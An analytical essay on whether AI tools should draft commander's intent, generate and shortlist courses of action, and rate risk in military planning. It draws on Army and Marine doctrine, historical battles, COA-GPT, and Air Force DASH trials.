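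In the Marine order format that Ettore described, each unit's order repeats the higher commander's intent in its first paragraph, so a brigade commander's wording appears in the order of every battalion in the brigade.

### When the plan fails or the radio goes dead

Commanders came to rely on stated intent because they could no longer see their whole force. Ryan's *Initiative and Intent*, an Army monograph from the late 1990s, traces the change to the eighteenth century, when faster and more dispersed fighting began to push decisions down to subordinates. The Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* explains that commanders need to state their intent because they may lose all contact with a subordinate between issuing the order and the next lull in the fight.

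Under ADP 6-0, subordinates follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, perhaps because the enemy has done something unexpected or a better opportunity has appeared. If there is time, they contact the commander and recommend a change. If they cannot get through, or the opportunity will pass before they get an answer, they must act on their own within the intent. Before departing from the plan, they ask whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent.

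Two wartime cases in Army manuals show how this works. In July 1943, high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from the positions where they were supposed to protect an amphibious landing. Instead of spending hours trying to regroup, small groups cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and attacked nearby enemy positions. Some German reports put their strength at ten times the real figure. The U.S. Army's *Operations* (2022) describes the Battle of Midway in June 1942, where Lieutenant Commander Clarence McClusky led dive bombers from the carrier *Enterprise* to the Japanese fleet's expected position and found empty sea. Although he was running low on fuel and could not reach his ship by radio, he kept searching, followed a Japanese destroyer to the carriers and attacked. His bombers and a squadron from *Yorktown* fatally damaged three of the carriers.

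The paratroopers and McClusky had instructions that no longer made sense, and they acted well because they knew the purpose of those instructions. Such initiative can still fail. John Waldron, a squadron commander at Midway, left his formation on his own judgment, found the Japanese fleet first and lost every aircraft in his squadron. Officers accept that danger based on what they believe their commander wants, so they need good reason for that belief.

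### Why it matters who writes it

A battalion commander who abandons a written task to follow the higher commander's intent risks soldiers' lives, and probably a career, on a few sentences from someone who cannot be reached. ADP 6-0 assumes that subordinates will do this only if they trust the commander to back them afterwards. If they suspect that software wrote the intent and the commander only skimmed it, they have reason to hesitate, or to try to call for confirmation when there is no radio link, even if the text is correct.

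Who writes the intent also matters before the fighting starts, because the intent shapes the options the commander later chooses from. A commander who lets a tool supply the aim can still choose between plans, but all of them will serve that aim.

One fair objection is that little in a brigade's intent is original. According to *Warfighting*, the commander who assigns a unit's mission normally supplies the reason for it, and Marine planners take the purpose from an "in order to" phrase in the higher headquarters' order. AI tools did this sort of extraction well at Fort Polk, so a tool could often produce the right sentence for the bare purpose. But the division's order is less likely to state how much of the brigade its commander is prepared to lose, or which of two purposes to sacrifice if both cannot be met. A cut-off battalion will need answers to those questions, and only the commander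 can settle them.

The other objection is that staffs have long drafted this paragraph. The 2001 article found that commanders do not always write their own intent, and it accepts that a commander may ask the staff to recommend a text, provided the final version reflects the commander's own view of the purpose. This standard is weaker than Slim's but reasonable for human drafters. An officer who drafts the intent has usually heard the commander talk, can ask what a phrase meant, and can explain the intent to a battalion. A language model asked to explain it would generate a plausible answer whether or not that answer matched what the commander had in mind.

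### Four degrees of help

The lightest form of help is transcription, where the software writes down what the commander says. It may transcribe some words incorrectly, but the wording is still the commander's, and reading it back to catch errors takes a minute. Nothing in doctrine prohibits this.

Putting speech into order format can require a tactical choice, because the format uses doctrinal terms and everyday speech does not. "Hold them up till dark" has to become "delay", "block" or "fix", and each commits the unit to something different. The formatter makes that choice, perhaps without anyone noticing. The intent also needs formatting less than any other paragraph in the order, because the Army leaves its form to the commander. In the voice-to-order drafting that the captains described for the Modern War Institute, the recorded speaker was the plans officer, so any intent drawn from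 the recording was already that officer's version of what the commander wanted.

Next, the tool can propose wording for a purpose and end state that the commander has already settled. Army doctrine writers work somewhat like this. Lawrence reports in DefenseScoop that they gave a tool some initial thoughts, got three paragraphs back and kept one sentence, which one of the writers, Scott McMahan, called "really powerful and useful". A borrowed sentence does little harm in a long manual, but in a four-sentence intent it could be the one everybody remembers. It is also easy to accept a polished phrase over a clumsier but more accurate one.

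At the furthest degree, AI proposes the purpose itself. D6.1, the 2nd Cavalry Regiment's AI persona of its commander, Colonel Neal, came close to this. Major Mike Eads, then the regiment's executive officer, wrote in From the Green Notebook that he built it in about eight hours, partly by answering ChatGPT's questions about Neal and partly from Neal's written guidance and personality test result. In a command post exercise, D6.1 produced the problem statement, the mission statement, the criteria for judging options, and the initial and updated planning guidance, so the staff never had to wait for these inputs.

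Eads does not list the intent among the products, and he wants officers to vet whatever the persona generates. But a mission statement includes a purpose, and on the 1997 chart the guidance comes from the commander. By the time Neal reviewed the courses of action, the staff had already been working towards an aim inferred from his habits. A persona may predict fairly well what a colonel usually wants, but it will be least accurate when he wants something unusual, which is when his staff most needs to hear from him.

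In other designs, the intent still comes from the commander. Noll and McConnell (2026), in *Designing AI Integration*, describe a prototype from the Army's staff college in which an AI "chief of staff" receives the commander's guidance and assigns work to other AI agents. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine soldiers stating their intent to a swarm of autonomous machines, including the purpose, limits and preferences. The human still supplies the aim, but the soldier and the software would need to share enough points of reference, which is a hard problem.

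The firmest distinction is between the purpose of the intent and its wording. The purpose and the end state are personal to the commander, in the previous section's sense of the term, but any person or tool may write down what the commander dictates.

The two middle degrees are hard because wording and purpose can't be fully separated. People often find out what they mean by trying to write it, and a commander who starts from a draft may never do that thinking. Read strictly, ADP 6-0's "personally prepare" rules out proposed wording, while the Marine article's standard would allow it. A workable test is whether the commander stated the purpose and end state before seeing any draft, and can answer a battalion commander's questions about the final text without looking at it.

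Another argument for the strict reading is that a tool can save little time here. A commander might take fifteen minutes to write four sentences by hand, a small part of the time that even the brigade at Fort Polk spent on an order.

### From "delay until dark" to "defeat before dark"

A small change in wording can change the commander's intent. Suppose a brigade is covering its division as the division moves back across a river to a new defensive line. The division needs until nightfall, at eight, to finish digging in. The brigade commander dictates, "Delay the enemy until dark so the division can get set behind the river. I want us back across tonight, with every battalion fit to fight tomorrow." A drafting tool turns the first sentence into "Defeat the enemy before dark to enable the division's defense."

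The new sentence reads well and still includes the enemy, the hour and the division, but it changes the brigade's task from delaying the enemy to defeating it. A delaying force gives up ground to gain time and tries not to become so entangled that it cannot break away. Defeating an enemy means leaving it unable or unwilling to carry on, which usually requires staying in the fight. The change from "until" to "before" also matters. Each quiet hour brings a brigade that must delay the enemy until dark closer to success, but leaves a brigade that must defeat the enemy before dark with less time to do so.

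One battalion holds a ridge in front of the bridges, with two companies forward and a third in reserve at the crossing. At five o'clock, jamming cuts the battalion's link to the brigade, and the leading enemy regiment halts to wait for fuel with a flank exposed. The plan does not cover this, so the battalion commander uses the intent to decide what to do.

If the battalion follows the intent as the commander spoke it, the enemy's halt helps. The battalion shells the regiment if it can spare the ammunition, keeps its reserve at the bridges and lets the time pass. Under the altered text, the battalion commander has three hours left and may not get another chance to attack the enemy while it is so exposed. The reserve company and one company from the ridge attack the flank, using artillery ammunition that the battalion had saved for its withdrawal. They may do well for an hour. Then a second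 enemy regiment arrives, the two companies cannot break away, and the one remaining company cannot hold both the ridge and the bridges. The enemy reaches the river before dark, while the division is still digging in.

The battalion commander asked both of the questions in ADP 6-0 and got the second one wrong only because the text of the intent was wrong. A more timid officer would have done less harm by sticking to the written task, which still read "delay". But *Warfighting* gives the intent precedence over the task, so the correct verb in the task would not have saved the battalion.

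Ordinary checking might well miss this. The AI errors that section chiefs caught at Fort Polk included wrong unit designations, phase lines in reverse order and invented names for control measures. An officer can check all of these against the map or the division's order, but can check a purpose only against the commander's memory and, if the staff kept it, the recording of what the commander said. Having that recording is a good reason to use transcription.

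Subordinates can also repeat the intent back. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman, telling him to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and leaving the method to him. Sherman replied six days later with his plan and a promise to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. If the battalion commander had told the brigade commander, "You want that regiment beaten by eight," the brigade commander would have caught the mistake at once. A staff officer with the same faulty draft might not have noticed it.

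### An "updated commander's intent" in a training exercise

AI has already written a commander's intent, among other products, at the Army's Command and General Staff College. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Thad Weist, the instructor who also co-wrote the article on the mission analysis trial, describes a two-week exercise there. In it, 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division in a simulated river crossing. The cell playing the corps, the headquarters above the division, consisted of one Medical Service officer with little experience of targeting or intelligence collection, so the college used an AI model on the Vantage platform as a virtual corps headquarters. The model worked from Army doctrine, the original corps order and the division's own briefing slides.

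The model produced summaries with intelligence updates, damage reports and news of the neighbouring divisions. They averaged twenty pages, while summaries in earlier years had rarely exceeded three. Weist reports that they also "included updated commander's intent" and guidance on reallocating close air support.

Weist does not say who wrote the updated intent or who checked it. Most likely, the model generated the text and the Medical Service officer, the only person he places in the cell, passed it on. We don't know whether that officer prompted for a new intent, edited it or compared it with the one in the original order. Weist also doesn't mention anyone playing the corps commander. If nobody did, the students received an intent that belonged to no actual commander, and nobody could have told them whether the text was right.

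This is less alarming in a classroom, where instructors regularly make up the orders of imaginary headquarters and no soldier's life depended on these. It would be dangerous in a real corps, because a division's intent has to fit within the corps commander's, and a change at the top would alter the aim of every unit below. The staff also fed the model's summaries back into the system as reference material, so an error in one day's intent could have become a source for the next day's. Soldiers should be able to remember the intent, but a single paragraph is easy to overlook in twenty pages.

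Weist warns that officers under time pressure may accept machine-made products uncritically, and he calls for human oversight and validation. Yet he cites the updated intent, along with the air support guidance, as evidence of how much more the headquarters could produce. Under ADP 6-0, a corps commander would have had to prepare the intent personally.

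## Choosing the course of action and the decisive operation

Quite different plans can serve the same intent. For example, a brigade must seize a bridge so that its division can cross a river, and its staff offers two courses of action (COAs). Under COA 1, two of the three battalions attack straight down the main road to the bridge while the third waits in reserve. Under COA 2, one battalion attacks the defenders at the bridge to hold their attention, another walks through a forest to a ford upstream and takes the bridge from behind, and the third is again in reserve. COA 1 reaches the bridge hours earlier, but the road is in full view of the enemy's artillery. COA 2 keeps more of the brigade under cover.

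The Army's 1997 chart and *COA Comparison and Decision*, a Marine Corps University training module, both give the choice of a course of action to the commander. But by the time the commander chooses, other people, and perhaps software, have already decided a good deal.

### From sketch to approval

Planners begin developing options by estimating how strong each side is. According to The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, US doctrine has no formal method for this and leaves it largely to judgment, even though the estimate also affects who wins the staff's war games. Two competent planners can therefore disagree about whether two battalions are enough for a given task. A software designer who wants a number has to choose a formula.

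The staff then sketches options and drops those that fail the Army's tests. Among other things, an option must be feasible in the time and space available, acceptable (the gain must justify the resources, losses and risk involved), suitable for the mission, and distinguishable from the others. A hurried staff can easily produce options that fail the last test. If two options send the same battalions down the same road and differ only in where the reserve waits, the commander has little choice.

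Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* gives the war game four purposes: to test each option against "a thinking adversary", to improve it, to find its strengths and weaknesses, and to understand the problem better. Software might handle much of the first three. But players come to understand the problem by playing, and officers who received a finished result in two minutes would miss most of that understanding unless they went back through the moves. The Army is nonetheless interested in using AI in war games. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes work with language models in war games at the Command and General Staff College and calls it a "concrete blueprint" for staffs.

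The commander can accept the option the staff recommends, change it, combine parts of two options, or reject them all and have the staff start again.

### What the decisive operation settles

The three captains from the 101st Airborne would not give AI the task of "selecting the decisive operation." In COA 2, the decisive operation is the attack from the ford, because that attack takes the bridge. Many other choices follow from the commander's decision. The ford battalion gets the engineers and priority for artillery support. The battalion in front of the bridge has to use whatever is left to keep the defenders facing away from the ford attack. The reserve waits near the forest track instead of on the main road, so that it can reinforce the ford.

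The commander could instead make the attack at the bridge decisive and treat the march to the ford as a diversion. The arrows on the map would hardly change, but the artillery and the reserve would go to the battalion at the bridge, and a delay at the ford would matter much less. A tool that drew every arrow correctly but misidentified the decisive operation would therefore produce a different plan from the commander's.

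The U.S. Army has moved away from the term "decisive operation", however. *ADP 3-0* (2019) sorted operations by purpose, as decisive, shaping or sustaining, and separately ranked units as main or supporting efforts. *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) lists three models that commanders commonly use to organise an operation, and none includes the decisive operation. The first uses assigned areas, the second uses deep, close and rear operations, and the third uses the main effort, the supporting effort and the reserve.

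A unit is the main effort when its mission at a given moment is "most critical to overall mission success". Supporting efforts get only the minimum they need. Part of the older idea of the decisive operation remains, since the unit that directly accomplishes the mission is usually the main effort while it does so.

The Army revised FM 3-0 in March 2025. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority* attributes the revision to the persistent threat from drones. That threat gives no obvious reason to bring back the decisive operation, so the 2022 scheme probably still stands. The 2019 definition also looks out of date. Maxwell (2025), in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, quotes a passage from the new edition that takes its definition of multidomain operations, the Army's current concept of fighting, from ADP 3-0. The 2019 edition of ADP 3-0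 was about an earlier concept, unified land operations, so the Army must have rewritten that manual too.

The captains therefore used "decisive operation" in 2026, although the Army's main operations manual, FM 3-0, had left the term out of its framework in 2022. This does no harm in conversation, since FM 3-0 allows commanders to use any model they find useful as long as it is consistent with that of their higher headquarters. The Marines' planning guide also still uses "decisive" and "shaping" alongside the main effort.

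The distinction matters more in a written rule about what AI may do. An operation has one decisive operation throughout, but commanders typically shift the main effort at least once during the fighting. In COA 2, the battalion at the bridge might be the main effort for the first two hours and the ford battalion after that. A reserve becomes the main effort as soon as the commander commits it. If a headquarters took the captains' list and replaced "decisive operation" with "main effort", the rule would therefore cover a series of choices made in combat, including when to commit the reserve, instead of one choice made during planning. Army doctrine has long treated committing the reserve as a decision the commander normally makes personally, so the wider rule may be better, but a headquarters should adopt it on purpose. It would be clearer to drop both labels and list the decisions that stay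 with the commander: which unit's task accomplishes the mission, who gets priority of support in each phase, and what the reserve is for.

### How the weights carry the decision

Suppose the staff scores the two options for the bridge from 1 to 5 on speed, protection and flexibility, with 5 the best.

| | Speed | Protection | Flexibility | Total, equal weights | Total, speed doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
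| COA 1 (main road) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| COA 2 (ford) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 13 |

With equal weights, COA 2 wins by 11 to 10. If speed counts double, COA 1 wins by 15 to 13, although the road, the forest and the enemy are the same in both columns. COA 1 wins whenever speed counts for more than one and a third times as much as each of the other criteria. A war game cannot determine whether speed should count for that much. That depends on what the commander wants from the operation, so the criteria should come from the commander's intent.

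The staff can effectively double a criterion's weight by adding a second criterion that measures the same thing. If they add "tempo" as a fourth criterion and give the options the same scores as for speed, COA 1 wins by 15 to 13 even though all four criteria are weighted equally. Ranking the options instead of scoring them also changes the result. If the better option on each criterion gets 2 points and the worse gets 1, COA 2 leads by 5 to 4. Doubling the weight of speed then produces only a 6 to 6 tie, because ranks don't reflect how much faster COA 1 is.

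Adding up points also assumes that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. But if the enemy's reinforcements will reach the bridge in six hours and the ford route takes eight, COA 2 fails, however well it protects the troops.

Army staffs have had trouble with these tables for years. The U.S. Army's own manual, *FM 6-0 Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), contained mistakes until a 2016 change that "corrects errors in how to weight evaluation criteria". In the journal *Army Chemical Review*, Captain Jonathan Schropfer called improper weighting a common mistake that gives staffs incorrect results. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns against relying too heavily on quantitative metrics and algorithmic output, and counts Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam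 War, among the historical failures.

The table is still useful because officers have to give reasons and the commander can see where they disagree. But a commander who sees only "15 to 13" is relying on someone else's decision about speed. When Colonel Neal's AI persona supplied the criteria, software helped decide what would count before there were any options to score.

### COA-GPT

Software can now write courses of action too. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) is an early and unusually open account of how this works. The two Army Research Laboratory researchers built their system on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.

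A standing prompt assigned the model the role of a commander's assistant and specified the commands it could use and the format of its answer. The prompt included only a few sentences of doctrine, which named six forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. For each option it wrote, the model also had to explain why the option was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable.

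The user then gave the model the problem. In the experiment, sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by bridge, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The model received the coordinates of four bridges and the type and position of every unit on both sides, which is far more than a real staff knows about its enemy. Another version also received an image of the map. Within seconds, the model returned a plan with a name, a short description and one command for each unit. A command could send a unit to a point, fighting any enemy it met on the way, or send it to attack a particular enemy unit.

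Before approving a plan, a person could ask for changes in ordinary language. Goecks and Waytowich used the same two requests every time to keep the comparison fair. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to leave one bridge to the scout unit alone and send the other ground units in two groups towards the enemy's artillery.

The approved plan then ran in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, with altered siege tanks standing in for Abrams tanks. The enemy followed a script in which it moved to fixed positions at three crossings and fired at anything that came within range, while its aviation unit flew a set patrol. The Marines' "thinking adversary" would have been harder to beat, and Goecks and Waytowich list a more realistic opponent as future work.

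The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. A plan gained ten points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for every retreat across a bridge and every friendly unit destroyed. With text alone and no feedback, COA-GPT scored higher on average than the earlier AI systems, including one trained on 112,000 simulated battles. With the image added but still no feedback, it scored about the same as those systems. Feedback raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version's average score was 3.4 per cent lower than a human expert's.

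That is a strong result for a 2023 model given a few lines of doctrine, and today's models are much more capable. But the feedback in the second request settled where the force would mass and what it would attack, which is most of what a commander decides by naming a main effort. The experiment therefore partly showed that one sentence from a person who knew where to mass could improve the model's plan.

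COA-GPT's plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods, even after feedback. The human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because each of COA-GPT's units got a single command at the start and could not adjust, whereas the expert controlled the units with mouse and keyboard throughout. The test therefore doesn't show how a plan written in advance by the expert would have done. The scoring also let one destroyed enemy unit cancel out one lost friendly unit, a trade that a commander might not accept.

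COA-GPT also ran its simulations only after a person had approved the plan, whereas an Army staff war-games its options first so that the commander knows how each one performed before choosing. A headquarters that adopted such a tool should run the simulations before approval, which would be an easy change.

### A 2026 design from South Korea

More recent designs cover more of the planning process. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), from South Korea's defence ministry, a university and the country's defence research agency, proposes a system but does not report a trial of it.

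A language model first extracts the tasks and purpose from the higher headquarters' order. Other models process images, speech and sensor data to find the enemy. Where the sensors detect nothing, a generative model estimates the positions of missing units from the terrain and the enemy's doctrine. That doctrine might, for example, place artillery behind high ground and command posts on top of it. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. The system then generates options and tests them against the enemy's most likely plan in an AI war game. It ranks them by probability of success, expected losses and reliability, and recommends the "optimal" one to the commander.

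This design is closer to a staff's real problem than COA-GPT because it tries to build a picture of the enemy, whereas COA-GPT was given a complete one. Marking guessed enemy positions with dashed lines is a sensible precaution, provided the guesses are still visible when the war game reports a percentage. A 70 per cent chance of success is less reliable if it depends on a guessed enemy position.

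The ranking also conceals several other judgments. For larger formations, Park and colleagues would give every unit a combat power index, which quantifies what US doctrine leaves to judgment. The AI war game would learn partly from options that people chose as best in past tactical discussions, so it would tend to reproduce their preferences. An option that does well against the enemy's most likely plan may also fail against the most dangerous one, which US staffs normally consider too.

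Current AI can't generate "all possible CoA options" if the phrase is meant literally, though Park and colleagues also believe it can once it has the routes, the enemy's positions and the friendly forces. Any planner, human or machine, leaves out almost all the possible options. In COA-GPT's game, there are about 4.3 billion ways to assign the sixteen units to the four bridges, even before considering when each unit moves or what it does after crossing.

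The paper is inconsistent about who chooses the course of action. In one passage, the system recommends an option and explains in which phase an advantage or weakness appears, so that the commander can judge whether the option is the best. In another, the system "autonomously carries out" all four steps of planning, the last of which is selection. The explanations would help a commander a good deal in the first case, but in the second they would only describe a choice the system had already made.

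### The Air Force's trials

The best-known figures on machine-generated options come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments the US Air Force ran in 2025. The experiments focused on air battle management, in which operators match aircraft and other forces to problems as they arise.

DASH 2 brought operators and software developers together for two weeks in August at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and created 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300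 per problem, and that their accuracy was on par with humans'.

In one case, the Air Force calculated that a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. At 70 per cent, about 90 of every 300 solutions would be unusable, and someone would have to identify them. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an official view that was more cautious than the press release and still called for "a human to decide this is the right thing to do".

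The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH 3 the machines generated courses of action in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, time, force mix and routes. Humans typically took around 19 minutes. The humans' options were 48 per cent "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 per cent for the best machine's.

The best machine's 97 per cent is far above the 48 per cent for humans, but the human figure reflects typical performance. The best human team might have done much better, and the average machine worse. "Viable" also means only that an option could work, so both plans for seizing the bridge would count as viable. Software is suited to checking fuel and routes because these checks have definite answers, such as whether a plan has enough fuel. It is much harder to mark a plan right or wrong on the job it gives the reserve in a river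 crossing.

Still, more than half of the options made by hand failed a fairly basic test, which should worry anyone who assumes that such options are sound.

### Who should write the options

Colonel Bell, whose brigade built its options by hand, told reporters that a headquarters needed "the expertise of a skilled staff" for this task. Breaking Defense noted that AI experts and some in the military often promote the same task as a key use for AI. In 2024, the US government invited small businesses to propose ways of automating work on courses of action, according to *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025).

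People who want machines to write options argue mainly that machines work faster and can consider a wider range of options. Park and colleagues think that faster movement and longer-range weapons have made the battlefield too large and complicated for people to plan in the traditional way. Goecks and Waytowich hope that commanders and software together will explore more possibilities than a staff could alone. They have a point, because a tired staff with a few hours left may produce one plan it believes in and two more only to fill out the briefing. A tool that suggests another workable option, such as crossing at a ford, would be useful then.

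Bell's technical objection that language models handle three-dimensional space poorly may not hold for later models. COA-GPT's trouble with the map image fits the objection, but that was an old model, and Bell was describing the tools his brigade had in the spring of 2026. A headquarters should test its own tool on terrain its officers know.

The better argument for working by hand is that planners learn from it. An officer who has drawn the route through the forest knows that it depends on one track staying dry and will think of that when it starts to rain, while one who received the same route from a tool may know only that it scored well. Bell, who was at the map with his plans officer, also saw which ideas they dropped and why.

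Both sides can have most of what they want if the planners first develop their own options by hand, then ask the tool for one that assigns the decisive operation to a different unit or uses ground they have ignored. The tool can still widen the choice, and the staff still understands its own plans. Starting with the tool's proposal is riskier because people tend to stay close to the first proposal they see. Planning by hand first takes time, which a brigade with a day to plan has but a battle manager with one minute to respond may not.

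### How a shortlist settles the outcome

A tool that generates 300 options has to hide nearly all of them, since no commander can compare 300 plans. Suppose the brigade's tool also considers two variants of the attack down the main road. COA 3 sends all three battalions at once and keeps no reserve. COA 4 leads with one battalion and keeps two in reserve. The tool gives speed double weight and shows the commander the top three options.

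| | Speed | Protection | Flexibility | Total, equal weights | Total, speed doubled | Shown to the commander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COA 1 (main road) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| COA 2 (ford) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 13 | No |
| COA 3 (road, no reserve) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 14 | Yes |
| COA 4 (road, large reserve) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 14 | Yes |

The commander now has three options and a recommendation, and is free to choose, but all three have the brigade attack down the road. None of them uses the ford, which has the highest total under equal weights. Even if the commander studies the plans carefully, questions the staff closely and rejects the recommendation, the ford will not be considered unless somebody in the room thinks of it independently.

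Some human staffs do this too, by presenting a favourite between two plans that nobody would pick. But a commander can ask the plans officer what else the staff considered, and will usually get an answer. With a tool, the commander can find out only if the designers made it keep the discarded options and the weights it used. The number of options also makes discarded ones harder to track, because a staff can remember the one plan it dropped out of four, but nobody can remember 297 discarded plans.

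When an AI tool has weighted the criteria and shortlisted the courses of action, the commander's final yes or no decides very little. Leaving the commander only that approval worked tolerably well when the commander knew the staff and could see how it had reached its options. To keep the choice, the commander has to decide personally, before the tool produces its shortlist, what the criteria are, how much each one counts and, at least provisionally, which unit's task should be decisive.

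A commander can set the weights in a few minutes after mission analysis, before any scores exist to influence them. The staff can require every option to differ in its decisive operation or main route, which would have removed COA 3 or COA 4 and returned the ford option to the list. The staff can also have the tool show which option wins under several weightings. In this example, one extra line showing the result with equal weights would have brought COA 2 to the commander's attention.

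## Accepting risk

Somebody has to accept a risk whichever route the brigade takes to the bridge. Enemy artillery can hit a column on the main road, and a battalion that detours by the ford may arrive too late. In their Modern War Institute article about Fort Polk, three captains would not let an AI tool accept either risk for their brigade.

Commanders are supposed to prepare their intent personally, but the Army expects them to delegate much of the work of accepting risk. That makes it harder to say who decides whether to accept a risk.

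### Five steps and a matrix

The U.S. Army manual *Risk Management* (ATP 5-19, 2021) sets out a five-step procedure. The staff identifies hazards, which are conditions that could hurt people, damage equipment or weaken the mission, and then assesses each one. In the third step, the staff develops precautions, called controls, and the commander decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Soldiers then put the controls in place, and their leaders supervise them and evaluate whether the controls work.

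Suppose supply trucks have to follow the ford battalion along the forest track at night, and one edge of the track is crumbling. The crumbling edge is the hazard. The staff separately estimates how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, then looks up the level of risk in a matrix.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
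| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A catastrophic event kills somebody, destroys a vital system or makes the whole mission fail. A critical event puts at least three people in hospital or significantly weakens the unit. A moderate event causes days of lost work or minor damage, and a negligible one requires little more than first aid.

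ATP 5-19 uses words for probability differently from everyday English. Its example of a "likely" event is one that would happen at some point in about 1,000 exposures without controls. For "frequent", the figure is about 500. A planner who took "likely" to mean "more probable than not" would rate many hazards too low, and a language model that learned the word from ordinary English could make the same mistake.

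The staff thinks a truck is likely to go over the edge and put several soldiers in hospital, so the matrix rates the risk as high. Engineers could mark the edge with tape, and a soldier on foot could guide each truck past the worst stretch. If those controls reduce the probability to "seldom", the risk falls to medium. The commander decides whether to accept this residual risk, not the initial one. But the lower rating holds only if soldiers carry out the controls. If drivers who are running late skip the guide, the risk goes back up while the worksheet still shows medium.

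The staff also has to rate the mission as a whole. The overall risk level can't be lower than that of the worst hazard, but the commander may set it higher. In an example from ATP 5-19, every hazard is low, but the commander rates the mission as medium because there are so many of them. This is reasonable because if ten independent hazards each have a 5 per cent chance of stopping a mission, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. Software can easily calculate this combined risk, but the matrix rates only one hazard at a time.

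Even the manual's examples don't fit the matrix very well. In a sample order, a company has to ford a river and take over another unit's position. The order rates both the crossing and the danger of fratricide (killing or wounding one's own side) as low. But either could kill a soldier, and the matrix has no low rating for a potentially fatal hazard, however unlikely it is. Elsewhere the manual gives fratricide as an example of an "occasional" event, which would make a fatal case a high risk. The ratings in the sample order presumably reflect what its writer expected to happen, rather than the worst that could happen.

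Two careful officers could therefore give the same hazard different ratings, and so could two AI tools. ATP 5-19 allows for this and puts competence, experience and lessons learned above "any set of alphanumeric codes". The Naval Safety Command's *Risk Management Guide 2026* (2026) likewise calls risk assessment "a qualitative process that incorporates commander's judgment", with numbers used where relevant.

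AI should still be useful for the first two steps. ATP 5-19 recommends looking for hazards in accident data, regulations and reports on past operations, among other sources, which together are far more than a staff can read in a night. But a tool that fills in the worksheet combines two estimates into a single rating such as "medium", and someone has to check both estimates.

### Risk to the mission and risk to the force

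Officers distinguish risk to the mission, the danger that it will fail, from risk to the force, the danger of losing people and equipment. Reducing one can increase the other. Guiding the trucks past the crumbling edge one at a time protects the drivers, but it might take an hour, and the battalion at the ford might run short of ammunition before the trucks arrive.

The matrix doesn't separate risk to soldiers from risk to the mission, since it rates both a soldier's death and the failure of the whole mission as catastrophic. *The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program* (2023), U.S. Army regulation AR 385-10, also treats a loss of $2.5 million or more as catastrophic. Grouping these losses together is reasonable for classifying accidents, but it does little to help a commander who must decide how many soldiers to risk for a bridge.

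When a commander's responsibilities conflict, the U.S. Army's ADP 6-0 puts the mission before soldiers and soldiers before resources. This order is not absolute. ADP 6-0 also tells commanders to let the importance of the mission guide how much risk to soldiers they accept, so a minor mission justifies fewer losses than a vital one. A program could easily apply an absolute order, but that would require a commander to sacrifice any number of lives for the slightest improvement in the chance of success.

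ATP 5-19 requires the potential benefit to outweigh the potential loss. It forbids unnecessary risk, which contributes nothing meaningful to the mission or needlessly endangers lives, but adds that commanders "need not be risk averse". These rules do not specify how much benefit is enough to justify a given risk.

### Who may accept which risk

Under the 2022 edition of the U.S. Army's FM 3-0, commanders are to ensure that risk acceptance is "delegated to the appropriate echelon". The idea is that the person who accepts a risk should know the facts and have the means to do something about it.

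Under ATP 5-19, the responsible commander sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk he or she will accept. Subordinates may accept risks within that tolerance, but must pass the decision up if the available controls cannot bring a risk within it. A battalion commander whose brigade tolerates no more than medium risk can therefore approve the trucks on the forest track with the guide, but must ask the brigade before sending them without one. Any limit set by the division binds the brigade commander in the same way. So the captains' statement that accepting risk belongs to the commander is incomplete, because some risks are for that commander's superior to accept and many others are for subordinates.

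The Army has no single current table that matches levels of risk to ranks. Instead, AR 385-10 requires the commanders of the Army's major commands and the chief of the National Guard Bureau to publish their own rules on who may accept each level of risk. One U.S. Army garrison, the organisation that runs an Army post, divides the authority as follows (GS numbers are federal civilian pay grades).

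| Level of risk | Who may accept it at this garrison |
| --- | --- |
| Low | The director responsible for the work (GS-13 or 14), who may delegate it in writing to the next supervisor down (GS-10 to 12) |
| Medium | The same director, who may not delegate it further |
| High | The garrison commander, or the deputy (GS-15) if the commander is absent |
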